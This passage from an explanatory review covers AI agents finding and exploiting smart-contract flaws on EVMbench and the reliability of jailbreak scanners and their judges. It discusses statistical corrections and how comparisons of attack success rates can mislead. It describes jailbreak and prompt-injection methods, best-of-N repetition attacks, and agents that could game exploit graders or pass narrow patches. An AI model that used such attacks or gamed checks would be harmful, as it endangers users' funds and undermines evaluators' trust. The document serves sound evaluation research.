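The results on new incidents give little sign that memorised audits inflated the Detect scores. Seven of the eight agents found a larger share of the flaws in the incidents than in EVMbench. This does not rule out memorisation, because each incident has only one flaw to find, while an EVMbench audit can have several, and OpenAI observed that agents sometimes stop after finding one.

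The incidents varied widely in difficulty. At least seven of the eight agents found the flaw in six incidents, but every agent missed it in four others. Each agent had about 20 graded incidents, so the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's score of 65% runs from about 41% to 85%. That range includes every other agent's score except Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

EVMbench's developers concluded that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck". Peng and colleagues report that the evidence included tests in which the agent received hints. GPT-5.2 repaired 90.2% of the flaws when told which mechanism was broken. Its Exploit score rose from 62.5% to 76.4% with a hint about the mechanism, and to 95.8% with a further hint about the grading. The grading hint therefore raised the Exploit score more than help with finding the flaw did.

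Five agents each made one attempt at each of the new incidents, 110 attempts in total, and none produced a profitable attack. Each agent had six hours and a copy of the blockchain from just before the real attack. These models' average detection rate was roughly 50%, so about half of the attempts should have succeeded if finding the flaw were the only obstacle. Peng and colleagues say the agents often failed to understand how the contract depended on others, or could not combine the necessary steps.

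This shows that finding a flaw was not enough in that test, but it does not show that agents generally cannot exploit real contracts. Anthropic had earlier tested agents on SCONE-bench, a collection of contracts that attackers had exploited. According to a passage from its results quoted on skybrian-links, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 17 of 34 contracts attacked after the tested models' training data ended. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 had no successes on the 22 incidents, so differences in tasks, tools and conditions between the tests must account for much of the gap.

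Specialised systems have done better still. The system in *EvoPoC* (2026) reproduced 85 of 88 historical attacks, although it draws on a store of audit reports and analyses of past exploits that may cover some of the same cases. *CyberChainBench* (2026) found that, across 541 real incidents, agents still struggled most with repair. Whether finding, repairing or exploiting flaws is hardest therefore seems to depend on the targets and the conditions. A more direct test of the original claim would give agents a description of the flaw in each new incident and measure how much their success improved.

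### Scores of newer agents

EVMbench scores rose quickly after launch. In September 2026, Gao and colleagues published results for models current in late May. They ran each agent with and without 83 "skills", folders of instructions and reference material for auditing contracts.

| Agent | Listed flaws found (of 120) | Reports filed | Share of reports matching the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with skills | 97 (80.8%) | 293 | 33.1% |
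| GPT-5.5 | 79 (65.8%) | 274 | 28.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62 (51.7%) | 308 | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47 (39.2%) | 170 | 27.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 36 (30.0%) | 298 | 12.1% |

The best score, 80.8%, is well above the 47.5% that Peng and colleagues described as a detection ceiling months earlier. Newer models have appeared since. The skills also seem to have helped GPT-5.5, which opened at least one in every audit and found 16 to 22 more flaws with them in each of three pairs of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 never opened any skills and found only two more flaws with them available, which is well within ordinary variation.

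Some of this progress may come from prior exposure to the audits, since the tested models came out after EVMbench. Gao and colleagues argue that this matters less for their study because they compare the same model with and without skills. But 12 of the skills include case studies or collections of past incidents, which could overlap with the benchmark and inflate the gain from using skills.

The last column gives the paper's "disclosure precision", which counts every report that doesn't match a listed flaw as wrong, so it is best read as a minimum. GPT-5.5 with skills filed 196 unmatched reports, so its true precision could be anywhere from 33.1% to nearly 100%. Claude Opus 4.8 found 15 more listed flaws than Gemini 3.5 Flash but also filed 123 more unmatched reports, so it is unclear which is more precise.

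EVMbench also scores agents by the prize money that auditors received for each flaw the agents find. This score is less stable than the number of flaws found, because a few flaws with large prizes can change it considerably. In three runs without skills, GPT-5.5 found 79, 79 and 78 flaws, but these were worth 49.7%, 64.3% and 56.1% of the total prize money.

### Grading by executed result

Exploit mode avoids many of these problems because a program checks what the agent did instead of what it wrote. If the replayed transactions take money that the contract should have protected, the flaw is real, whether or not an auditor listed it. Related work cited in *Measuring Where Intent Gets Lost in Agentic Smart Contract Synthesis* (2026) supports this approach, finding that language-model auditors tend to have high recall and low precision, and that robust systems use a checker that is not a language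 model to make the final decision.

Grading by result can also reveal flaws that nobody knew about. Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in a simulator on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known vulnerabilities. Both agents found two new flaws and produced working exploits, worth $3,694 in total. The exploits confirmed the flaws without an answer list, but the test could not measure recall without one.

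The main drawback of grading by exploit is that it covers fewer kinds of vulnerability. Only 24 of EVMbench's original 120 vulnerabilities are in Exploit mode. OpenAI notes that its test blockchain cannot handle attacks that depend on precise timing or involve several blockchains. Nearly all the cases in *CyberChainBench* take place within one transaction, which excludes slower attacks such as manipulating a project's voting system. A grader that requires a profit also gives no credit for a flaw that lets someone freeze other people's money without gaining any.

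OpenAI looked for ways an agent could cheat the Exploit grader and fixed those it found. Paradigm's *Introducing EVMbench* says that every task has an answer key to confirm that a solution exists. Patch mode's tests check only particular attacks, so a repair could pass by blocking those attacks while leaving another way to exploit the same flaw.

Attackers had already used all 22 flaws in Peng and colleagues' incidents to steal money, so the flaws were real, but the agents' 110 exploit attempts confirmed none of them. Claude Opus 4.6 had correctly described 13 of the flaws in Detect mode. It would have received no credit for these under a benchmark that counted only the agents' own working exploits.

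Running exploits could still narrow the uncertainty in the earlier example. If agent B produced working exploits for 4 of its 50 unlisted reports, and its six listed findings were also real, its precision would be at least 10/56, or 18%, instead of 11%. Someone would have to examine the other 46 reports to determine whether they were real.

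## Four red-teaming scanners run on the same language models

EVMbench can confirm an exploit by checking account balances, but a scanner for AI models usually has to judge whether an attack worked from the model's reply alone. Brokman and colleagues examined how reliable these judgments are, in the first hands-on comparison of Garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval that they knew of. In late 2024 they ran the scanners' roughly 5,000 prompts on four language models and checked the scanners' judgments against 1,045 hand-labelled responses.

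All four models are now old, and the tools have changed too. The study used Garak 0.9.0.14, while NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes version 0.18.0, which has more than 190 probes (sets of prompts that test for one kind of failure). *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) still lists Garak, PyRIT and CyberSecEval among the most widely adopted frameworks, together with Promptfoo. The 2024 success rates therefore can't be applied to current models, but the reasons the scanners disagreed still matter.

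### Success rates for jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model ignore its restrictions. All four scanners test for jailbreaks, and each reported these success rates using its own prompts and judges:

| Scanner | Prompts | Command R | LLaMA 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
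| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

Command R looks like the least resistant model on three scanners, but on PyRIT it is nearly as resistant as the most resistant model. The order of the other models also changes between scanners. GPT-4o is the most resistant model on Giskard and the second least resistant on CyberSecEval.

Some of these changes could be due to chance, since GPT-4o and LLaMA differ by only two prompts out of 90 on Giskard, and all four models are within six points of each other on CyberSecEval. The reversal between Command R and Mistral Small is too large to be chance. Giskard succeeded with 51 of 90 prompts against Command R and 16 against Mistral Small, while PyRIT succeeded with about 25 of 310 against Command R and 93 against Mistral Small.

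### Different prompts and definitions

Garak's jailbreak category includes role-play prompts, encoded text and questions that a model should decline to answer. Giskard's includes prompts with added control characters, such as a backspace code, and tests whether these cause a large change in the output. PyRIT uses a language model to write its prompts. A model can be vulnerable to one of these methods but not another, so Giskard's and PyRIT's results for Command R could both be correct.

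The people running the scanners also had some influence on the prompts. Giskard and PyRIT supplied some attacks only as instructions, which the researchers followed to build the attacks. Another team could have produced different prompts and success rates.

Definitions differ even more in the code-generation category, where success rates were 46% to 82% on Garak and 10% to 20% on CyberSecEval. Garak's test consists of requests for malicious software, while much of CyberSecEval's test checks whether a model reproduces insecure programming habits, which it can do even if it refuses every request for malware. Command R had the second-highest rate on Garak's test and the lowest on CyberSecEval's.

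Some categories are also very small. PyRIT's multi-turn conversation test has only 20 prompts, and its 45% success rate against GPT-4o has a 95% interval of about 26% to 66%. The rates for the other three models are 31%, 19% and 9%, none of which corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 20. They may be averages over repeated runs, but the paper doesn't explain them.

According to AppSec Santa, a directory of security tools, Garak added confidence intervals for success rates in version 0.14.1. Such intervals account for chance variation, but they account for the judge's mistakes only if the calculation includes its measured error rates.

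### Mistakes by the judges

One of Giskard's rules classifies any response containing the word "unethical" as a refusal. It therefore marked an attack as failed when a model replied that it was "able and willing to make unethical content".

Another Giskard test had the opposite error. The tested model correctly refused to help break into a school's computer system. But a language model inside Giskard had generated a requirement that responses include a way for users to report problems. The refusal didn't include one, so the judge counted the attack as successful.

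Garak had the highest error rate in detecting successful attacks, at 37%. Brokman and colleagues do not make clear whether its judge missed 37% of the successful attacks or got 37% of all verdicts wrong. The figure appears to come from Command R's responses in the "context and continuation" category, which has 2,852 prompts. For this category, the researchers labelled 90 prompts from the Goodside and Misleading attacks. But the appendix lists only the Continuation attack under this category, so the 37% may not apply to most of the category's prompts.

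The researchers also discarded ambiguous responses, so the judges were tested only on clear cases. Their error rates are probably higher in ordinary use.

### Why the error margins cannot rank the scanners

Each success rate in the paper has a "margin of error", which the researchers use to measure how reliable the judges are. They conclude that PyRIT's judges were the most reliable, but they never define the margin, and its values range from 0.01% to 26.4%.

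The smallest margins can't be error rates. Garak's category of gradient-based attacks (prompts found by an optimisation method) has margins between 0.05% and 0.2%, but the appendix reports only 60 labelled prompts for it. The lowest nonzero error rate on 60 prompts is 1.7%, or 0.4% if the researchers labelled all four models' responses to each prompt (240 in total).

The researchers may have printed some fractions as percentages, in which case 0.12% should be 12%. The table below gives each scanner's average margin over all its categories and models under both readings.

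| Scanner | Average margin as printed | Average if values up to 0.2% are fractions |
|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | 8.1% | 12.3% |
| Giskard | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| Garak | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| CyberSecEval | 15.8% | 15.8% |

PyRIT ranks first under one reading and Giskard under the other, so the data don't show which is more reliable. Both have lower average margins than Garak and CyberSecEval, which rely mainly on fixed rules.

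If the margins are shares of wrong verdicts, judge errors cannot fully explain the largest gap in the jailbreak table. Garak's 73% success rate for Command R has a margin of 17.2%, so its true rate would be at least 56%. PyRIT's true rate would be at most 9%, even if its printed margin of 0.01% means 1%. The rest of the gap would have to come from differences in prompts and definitions.

### The same responses with a different judge

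Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), from the same research group at Fujitsu, later isolated the effect of the judge in *When Scanners Lie*. They ran Garak 0.13.2 on Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and collected about 23,000 responses in 25 attack categories. They then scored each response twice, once with Garak's default judges and once with the language model Grok 4.1. About 82% of Garak's built-in judges are fixed rules.

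The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six of them. Disagreement was 97% for Misleading attacks, which try to make a model support false claims, and 1.3% for Continuation attacks. If Garak's judges behaved similarly in 2024, using Misleading responses as the labelled sample for the context and continuation category would have greatly overstated that category's error rate.

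To estimate which judge was right, the researchers used a third language model, GPT-5.2, as a reference. Across the 22 unstable categories, the default judges matched the reference 72% of the time and Grok matched it 89% of the time. The results for six categories show how much this varied:

| Attack category | Default judges | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 2% | 94% |
| Requests for malware | 21% | 95% |
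| "DAN" role-play jailbreaks | 66% | 92% |
| Controversial topics | 51% | 60% |
| Leaks of training data | 88% | 79% |
| Automated multi-step jailbreaks (TAP) | 82% | 75% |

The default judges did better than Grok in four of the 22 categories, including the last two in the table. Neither did well on controversial topics. Erez and colleagues suggest that when both judges score badly, the definition of success may be ambiguous. They also suggest giving judges instructions specific to each attack. *AMT-X* (2026) makes a related criticism, that Garak and PyRIT leave the verdict to a single generic judge.

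Replacing all the default judges with Grok added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15. The highest accuracy, 89.9%, came from replacing only 17 of them. A majority vote among three language models was 88% accurate, slightly worse than Grok alone.

The reference is itself a language model, so Grok's score may include mistakes that both models make. Erez and colleagues also warn that success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. They calculated that range from the share of responses on which Grok and the reference disagreed, so it is an upper limit. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in a success rate, so the actual change is often smaller.

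### Correcting a success rate for judge errors

Researchers can correct a success rate if they know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a method that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. It needs two measures of the judge:

- Sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successful. This is the judge's recall.
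- Specificity is the share of failed attacks that the judge counts as failed, or one minus its false-positive rate.

The observed success rate combines correctly counted successes with failures that the judge mistook for successes:

- observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

- true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

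Suppose one scanner reports a 30% success rate for model A and another reports 25% for model B. The first scanner's judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.9. The second scanner's judge is stricter, with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.98.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed success rate | 30% | 25% |
| Calculation | (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) | (0.25 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) |
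| Corrected success rate | 25% | 40% |

Model B looked safer than model A only because its judge missed 40% of the successful attacks. In 1,000 attempts on model A, for example, 250 succeed, and the judge counts 225 of them plus 75 false alarms, for a total of 300. In 1,000 attempts on model B, about 400 succeed, but the judge counts only 240 of them plus 12 false alarms, for a total of 252.

The corrected rates are also uncertain, because people have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labelled responses. Let *o* be the observed rate from *n* attempts and *t* the corrected rate. Let *s* be the sensitivity, measured on *m*₁ successful attacks, and *c* the specificity, measured on *m*₀ failed ones. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as:

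- [*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *t*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

With 1,000 attempts on each model, and 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures for each judge, the 95% intervals would be about 18% to 32% for model A and 31% to 48% for model B. The difference between the models would still be clear. With only 20 labelled successes and 20 labelled failures for each judge, the intervals would widen to about 12% to 38% and 23% to 56%, and it would be uncertain which model ranked higher.

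### When one judge treats two models differently

Using the same judge for both models does not guarantee a fair comparison, because its error rates can depend on how each model writes. Suppose a single judge had the sensitivity and specificity from the example, 0.9 and 0.9 on model A and 0.6 and 0.98 on model B. A researcher who combined equal numbers of labels from both models would estimate a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.94. Correcting both scores with these averages gives 35% for model A and 28% for model B, when the true rates are 25% and 40%.

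A shared correction applies the same formula to both models' scores, so the higher score stays higher as long as the judge is better than chance. In the example, the correction widens the misleading gap from five points to seven.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case with exam questions. He measured judge quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when grading answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 when grading answers by Gemma 3 12B. A comparison using a shared correction then gave a result in the wrong direction with high confidence. Fiedler recommends checking the judge on labelled responses from each model before using the same correction for them.

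The same problem could affect comparisons of scanner results, although exam answers are easier to define as right or wrong than attack results. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025), for example, compared reasoning models with other models using Garak's verdicts on 35 types of probe. If the two groups tend to word their refusals differently, fixed rules could misjudge one group more often, and part of any measured difference between the groups would come from those errors.

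### Measured error rates for PyRIT's judges

Microsoft now measures the error rates of PyRIT's judges. Song (2026) explains in *Scoring Scorers* that the PyRIT team had noticed its language-model judges flagging off-topic replies as harmful and missing harmful content behind polite disclaimers. These observations were anecdotal, so Microsoft staff and outside experts spent months producing and grading several hundred responses.

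Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* gives the accuracy, precision and recall of several judges. The figures are consistent with a test set of 395 responses, 191 of them labelled as successful attacks, so specificity can also be calculated. The last two columns below show the observed rate that the formula gives for two hypothetical models.

| Judge (all use GPT-4o) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported if 10% of attacks succeed | Reported if 50% succeed |
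|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts anything except a refusal as success | 0.96 | 0.72 | 35% | 62% |
| Asks a true-or-false question, version 1 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 15% | 39% |
| Asks a true-or-false question, version 2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 13% | 31% |

The first judge has the highest F1, 0.85, but for a model that resists 90% of attacks, it would more than triple the measured attack success rate. Its F1 is high partly because nearly half of the test responses were successful attacks, much as Slither's precision was high on a balanced set of contracts. Microsoft lists the same judge type, model and temperature (a setting for randomness) for the other two judges, so something else, perhaps their instructions, must explain the difference in sensitivity.

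Even the judges with a specificity of 0.92 would report a success rate of about 8% for a model that resisted every attack. In 2024, PyRIT reported 7% to 9% for three of the four models, although it used earlier judges. False alarms can account for much of a success rate this low.

Correction helps less in such cases. A researcher who can label a fixed number of responses by hand could use those labels to correct the first judge with Lee and colleagues' method, or could label randomly chosen responses and count the successes. At a true success rate of 10%, the corrected estimate would have about 4.6 times the variance of the simple count, even with unlimited automatic verdicts. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and below 0.85, correction cannot be more precise than the simple count at any success rate.

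Responses without a usable verdict cause another error. A PyRIT bug report cited in *Agentic Security* (2026) says the tool's judges counted blocked responses and failed scoring attempts as unsuccessful attacks. This lowers the measured attack success rate, just as counting crashed runs as "not flagged" lowers a contract analyser's recall.

### Safety judges on difficult responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) makes the strongest criticism of automatic judges. It tested four specialised safety judges on responses from four open models to five types of attack. Another judge, StrongREJECT, was first used to select responses it classified as harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of them. The paper reports the four judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another, only slightly better than guessing.

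People judged only 1,437 of the selected responses to be harmful, so StrongREJECT's precision on this sample was 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside the harmful responses, but the counts give 22%.) False alarms like these favour attacks that generate thousands of responses until a judge flags one.

The near-chance accuracy applies only to these difficult cases. Clear refusals rarely reach the sample because StrongREJECT would not flag them. StrongREJECT had already misclassified the harmless responses in the sample, so other judges were likely to misclassify them too. The sample also excludes harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, a gap similar to the one in pooled labels for contracts.

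A judge can be very accurate overall and still produce a misleading attack success rate. For example, a judge might grade 1,000 responses, of which 900 are clear refusals that it classifies correctly. Of the other 100, 22 are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.57 on those 100. Its overall accuracy would be about 96%, but it would report about 46 successful attacks instead of 22.

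The study corrects success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but does not add back successes the judge missed. In the earlier example, the correction would give 22.5% for model A and 24% for model B, instead of 25% and 40%.

Using several judges did not solve the problem, because on some types of request they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, as contract analysers sometimes were. Agreement between whole scanners can also be misleading. 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, built its scanner on Garak, so agreement between the two scanners would be weak confirmation of a result.

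### How far human labellers agree

All these tests treat human labels as correct, and Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. There is little evidence for that assumption. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired people to label the other 4,272. They rechecked 90 of the assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts on whether a response was harmful. The 95% interval for that agreement rate is about 88% to 98%. If people mislabel 5% of both successes and failures, a true success rate of 10% will be measured as 14%.

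Erez and colleagues checked their reference judge against 200 human labels and found 93% agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. But the paper's first author made all 200 labels, so the result does not show whether two people would agree on the labels. The judge counted ten attacks as successful that the author had labelled failures, and missed four that the author had labelled successful. Seven of the ten came from two categories in which a model can carry out part of the attack without completing it.

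Agreement also depends on the type of harm. Microsoft measures it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, and calls values below 0.6 weak. When one GPT-4o judge and the human graders scored the severity of responses, their combined alpha was 0.85 for violence but 0.49 for computer exploits. The low value could come from the judge, disagreement among the graders, or both.

Some disagreement arises because labellers answer different questions. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether a model intended to comply, so they could mark instructions as harmful even if the instructions would not work. A labeller who asked whether the response would actually help someone could mark the same instructions as harmless. Similarly, a smart contract's label can depend on whether labellers record weaknesses or vulnerabilities.

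## When attack success rates can be compared

Correcting a judge's mistakes is not enough to make two attack success rates comparable. One rate may count a single attempt at each goal while the other counts the best of several hundred, or the two may cover different goals. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that reported success rates do not support many published conclusions about safer models or stronger attacks. Their main example is jailbreaking, in which the attacker has a goal such as getting a model to help build a phishing website.

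### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare red-teaming with a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive for three years on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. Doctors want to know the chance of survival for patients in general, which these percentages only estimate because they describe the patients in the trial. If the trial had recorded two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for the other, the comparison would be unfair however many patients took part.

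An attack success rate is also an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, researchers have to specify four things:

- the criterion for whether a response really is a success;
- the range of goals, and how common each kind is;
- the conditions, such as what the attacker knows and can change;
- the aggregation rule, which turns several attempts into one result per goal.

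In an experiment, a judge stands in for the criterion and a finite list of prompts stands in for the range of goals. Let *P* be a goal drawn at random from that range, *R*₁ to *R*ₖ the responses to *k* attempts at it, and *s* the criterion, which equals 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Two common success rates then estimate different probabilities:

- one attempt: the probability that *s*(*R*₁, *P*) = 1
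- best of *k*: the probability that *s*(*R*, *P*) = 1 for at least one of the *k* responses

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for meaningfully comparing attack success rates. Conceptual coherence requires that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing for the claim in question. Measurement validity requires that each observed rate accurately measures its own underlying probability. A larger sample only reduces chance variation, so it cannot fix a failure of either condition.

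A comparison of two models is valid only if the testing measures the same thing for both. Running the same test on both won't do this if a developer has trained the newer version of a model on the test's prompts. The tests also don't always have to be identical. For example, measuring toxic speech in Canada's two official languages requires different prompts in English and French, but a shared definition of toxic speech.

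### One attempt against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues' clearest example of a failure of conceptual coherence comes from a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 13B. One attack, GCG, uses optimisation to find a string of characters to add to the prompt. The other, generation exploitation, changes the settings that control how the model chooses its words. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for generation exploitation, and concluded that generation exploitation was more effective.

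For GCG, the researchers ran 500 optimisation steps on each goal and then collected one response. For generation exploitation, they tried 49 settings and collected eight responses with each, or 392 per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed only that one. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent responses would succeed 98% of the time. The two rates therefore don't show which attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would score GCG on the best of 392 of the strings it produced during optimisation.

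They also repeated the experiment with 49 responses per goal at every setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many goals but raised it slightly above zero for others, and a slight chance is often enough to produce a success in 49 attempts. The settings themselves mattered more on the smaller 7B model, where the single-attempt rate also rose noticeably with temperature.

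A further experiment tested whether elaborate jailbreaks do better than repeating the plain request. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods, counting the best of about 50 attempts, and the most successful reached 88% on Llama 2 7B. Chouldechova and colleagues sent that model the same 160 goals unaltered, 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one successful response for 83% of them. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is not reliable. But most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60%, so a new method's success can be credited to the method only if it beats repetition with the same number of attempts.

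### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

- 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attack attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, at least one of 50 attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Two equally vulnerable models could therefore have reported success rates of 2% and 64% if one was scored on a single attempt and the other on the best of 50.

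Converting one kind of rate into the other is harder than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that all goals are equally difficult. The three hypothetical models below all have an average success rate of 2% per attempt.

| How success is spread over the goals | Goals achieved at least once in 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every goal has a 2% chance | 64% |
| Chances vary widely (a beta distribution with α = 0.2 and β = 9.8) | 31% |
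| 4% of goals have a 50% chance, and the rest never succeed | 4% |

Real success rates also tend to rise more slowly with repeated attempts than the simple formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that prompt injection attacks, which hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attack had the same 4.7% chance of success on each attempt, independent of the others, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%.

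Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a way to predict the success rate for many attempts from a smaller number. They assume that the goals' success chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities. They estimate its parameter α from *n* attempts at each goal, and then use this approximation for a larger number *N*:

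- success rate at *N* = 1 − (1 − success rate at *n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α

For example, if 60% of goals succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the predicted rate for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or about 80%. A larger α means faster growth. (The paper says the opposite in one place, but its formulas are clear.)

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 goals with three attacks, two models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per goal, its predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which applied the repeated-attempts formula to each goal's observed rate, was off by 12 points. It predicted a zero chance of success for any goal with no successes in the first 100 attempts, although later attempts on some of those goals succeeded.

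They also found that the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. On GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters and capitals did worse on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. By the 15th attempt the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 93% of goals, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. Which attack is stronger therefore depends on how many attempts the attacker can make.

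The same attempts can produce two different rankings. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the report published with the model, includes tests of the older Claude Opus 4.8 operating a computer. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios.

| Claude Opus 4.8 | Share of all attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| With extended thinking | 7.14% | 7 of 14 |
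| Without extended thinking | 6.21% | 9 of 14 |

Extended thinking looks slightly harmful by the first measure and slightly helpful by the second, but these differences may be due to chance. The share of attempts is more relevant when the threat is an attacker who sends one message to thousands of users, while the share of scenarios is more relevant when the attacker can keep trying against a single target.

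Another way to aggregate attempts is to require all of them to succeed. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if a judge labelled it harmful ten times out of ten. Success rates were 12 to 24 points lower than with a single verdict. The judge's randomness caused the drop, which disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to zero.

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that single-verdict rates are inflated, but their stricter rule, which requires ten unanimous verdicts, measures something different. If a judge calls a borderline response harmful half of the time, the response has a 50% chance of counting as a success under the single-verdict rule and about a 0.1% chance under the stricter one. Neither figure is the true rate, which depends on whether the response meets the criterion. Their results also give single-verdict rates some support,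 because three attacks ranked in the same order under both rules. However, the test set had only ten prompts, so one changed result could move a rate by ten percentage points.

### Goals and judges that reverse a ranking

Two studies may use the same attack, judge and number of attempts but rank models differently on safety because their lists of goals differ. Suppose model A complies with 10% of requests for help with fraud and 60% of requests for political campaign material, while model B complies with 30% and 20%.

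| List of 100 goals | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 fraud, 20 political | 20% | 28% |
| 20 fraud, 80 political | 50% | 22% |

Both lists measure the models accurately, but they estimate different probabilities. A company mainly concerned about fraud would prefer model A, regardless of the overall rate on the second list.

Some goals do not belong on a list of harmful requests. In Chu and colleagues' study, models complied with 31% to 52% of the 160 goals when asked directly, without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten goals in the political category with the OpenAI policy that Chu and colleagues had used, and found that compliance would clearly break the policy for only one. Seven were borderline, often because they were phrased as questions about whether the model *could* do something forbidden instead of as requests to do it, and two were harmless. Chu and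 colleagues reported that a jailbreak succeeded on more than 80% of these political goals with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but that is weak evidence that the models broke the policy.

Similarly, a higher success rate for adult content than for hate speech doesn't show that a model is more vulnerable to requests for adult content, because those goals may be easier to achieve. The comparison would make sense if researchers drew both sets of goals from real requests, because the rates would then measure how often the model complies with each kind in practice.

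The judge can also reverse a ranking if its error rates differ between models, as in the earlier correction example. Such differences can distort the comparison even when the judge's overall accuracy is the same for each model. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The expected observed rates are 46% for system A and 60% for system B, because the judge misses more successes on A and counts more failures as successes on B.

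They also cite a real reversal from a jailbreaking study by Andriushchenko and colleagues:

| Judge | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 24% | 40% |
| Language model | 64% | 36% |

The verdicts on Sonnet barely changed, while the rate for Haiku nearly tripled. Either at least one judge made many errors on Haiku's responses, or the two judges applied different criteria. Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately for each model, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking it separately for each attack as well.

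### When a success rate is enough

Despite these problems, *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes the attack success rate as a standard metric throughout the literature. It is easy to calculate and understand, works for any model that answers prompts, and does not require a list of every failure. But Srivastava and colleagues warn that a rate from one session may not be reproducible, and recommend averaging several runs. They also advise against comparing rates between applications with different purposes, since a banking chatbot, for example, needs prompts about banking.

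Attack success rate works best when researchers change one thing and keep the rest of the test fixed. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent in 129 environments, with ten attempts in each, and a program checked whether the injected instruction had taken effect. With extended thinking and no additional safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, or about 406 of 1,290. With the company's strongest safeguards, one attempt succeeded. The model, scenarios, number of attempts and checking program were the same, so the safeguards almost certainly caused the drop. The result does not show how well they would work against new attacks designed to evade them.

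Attack success rates are harder to compare between companies. VentureBeat compared what four developers publish about prompt injection, and the figures can't be used to rank them. Anthropic reported results for four kinds of use and for different numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave one score for one kind of use, and Google published no such test. Meta used AgentDojo, a public set of 97 tasks.

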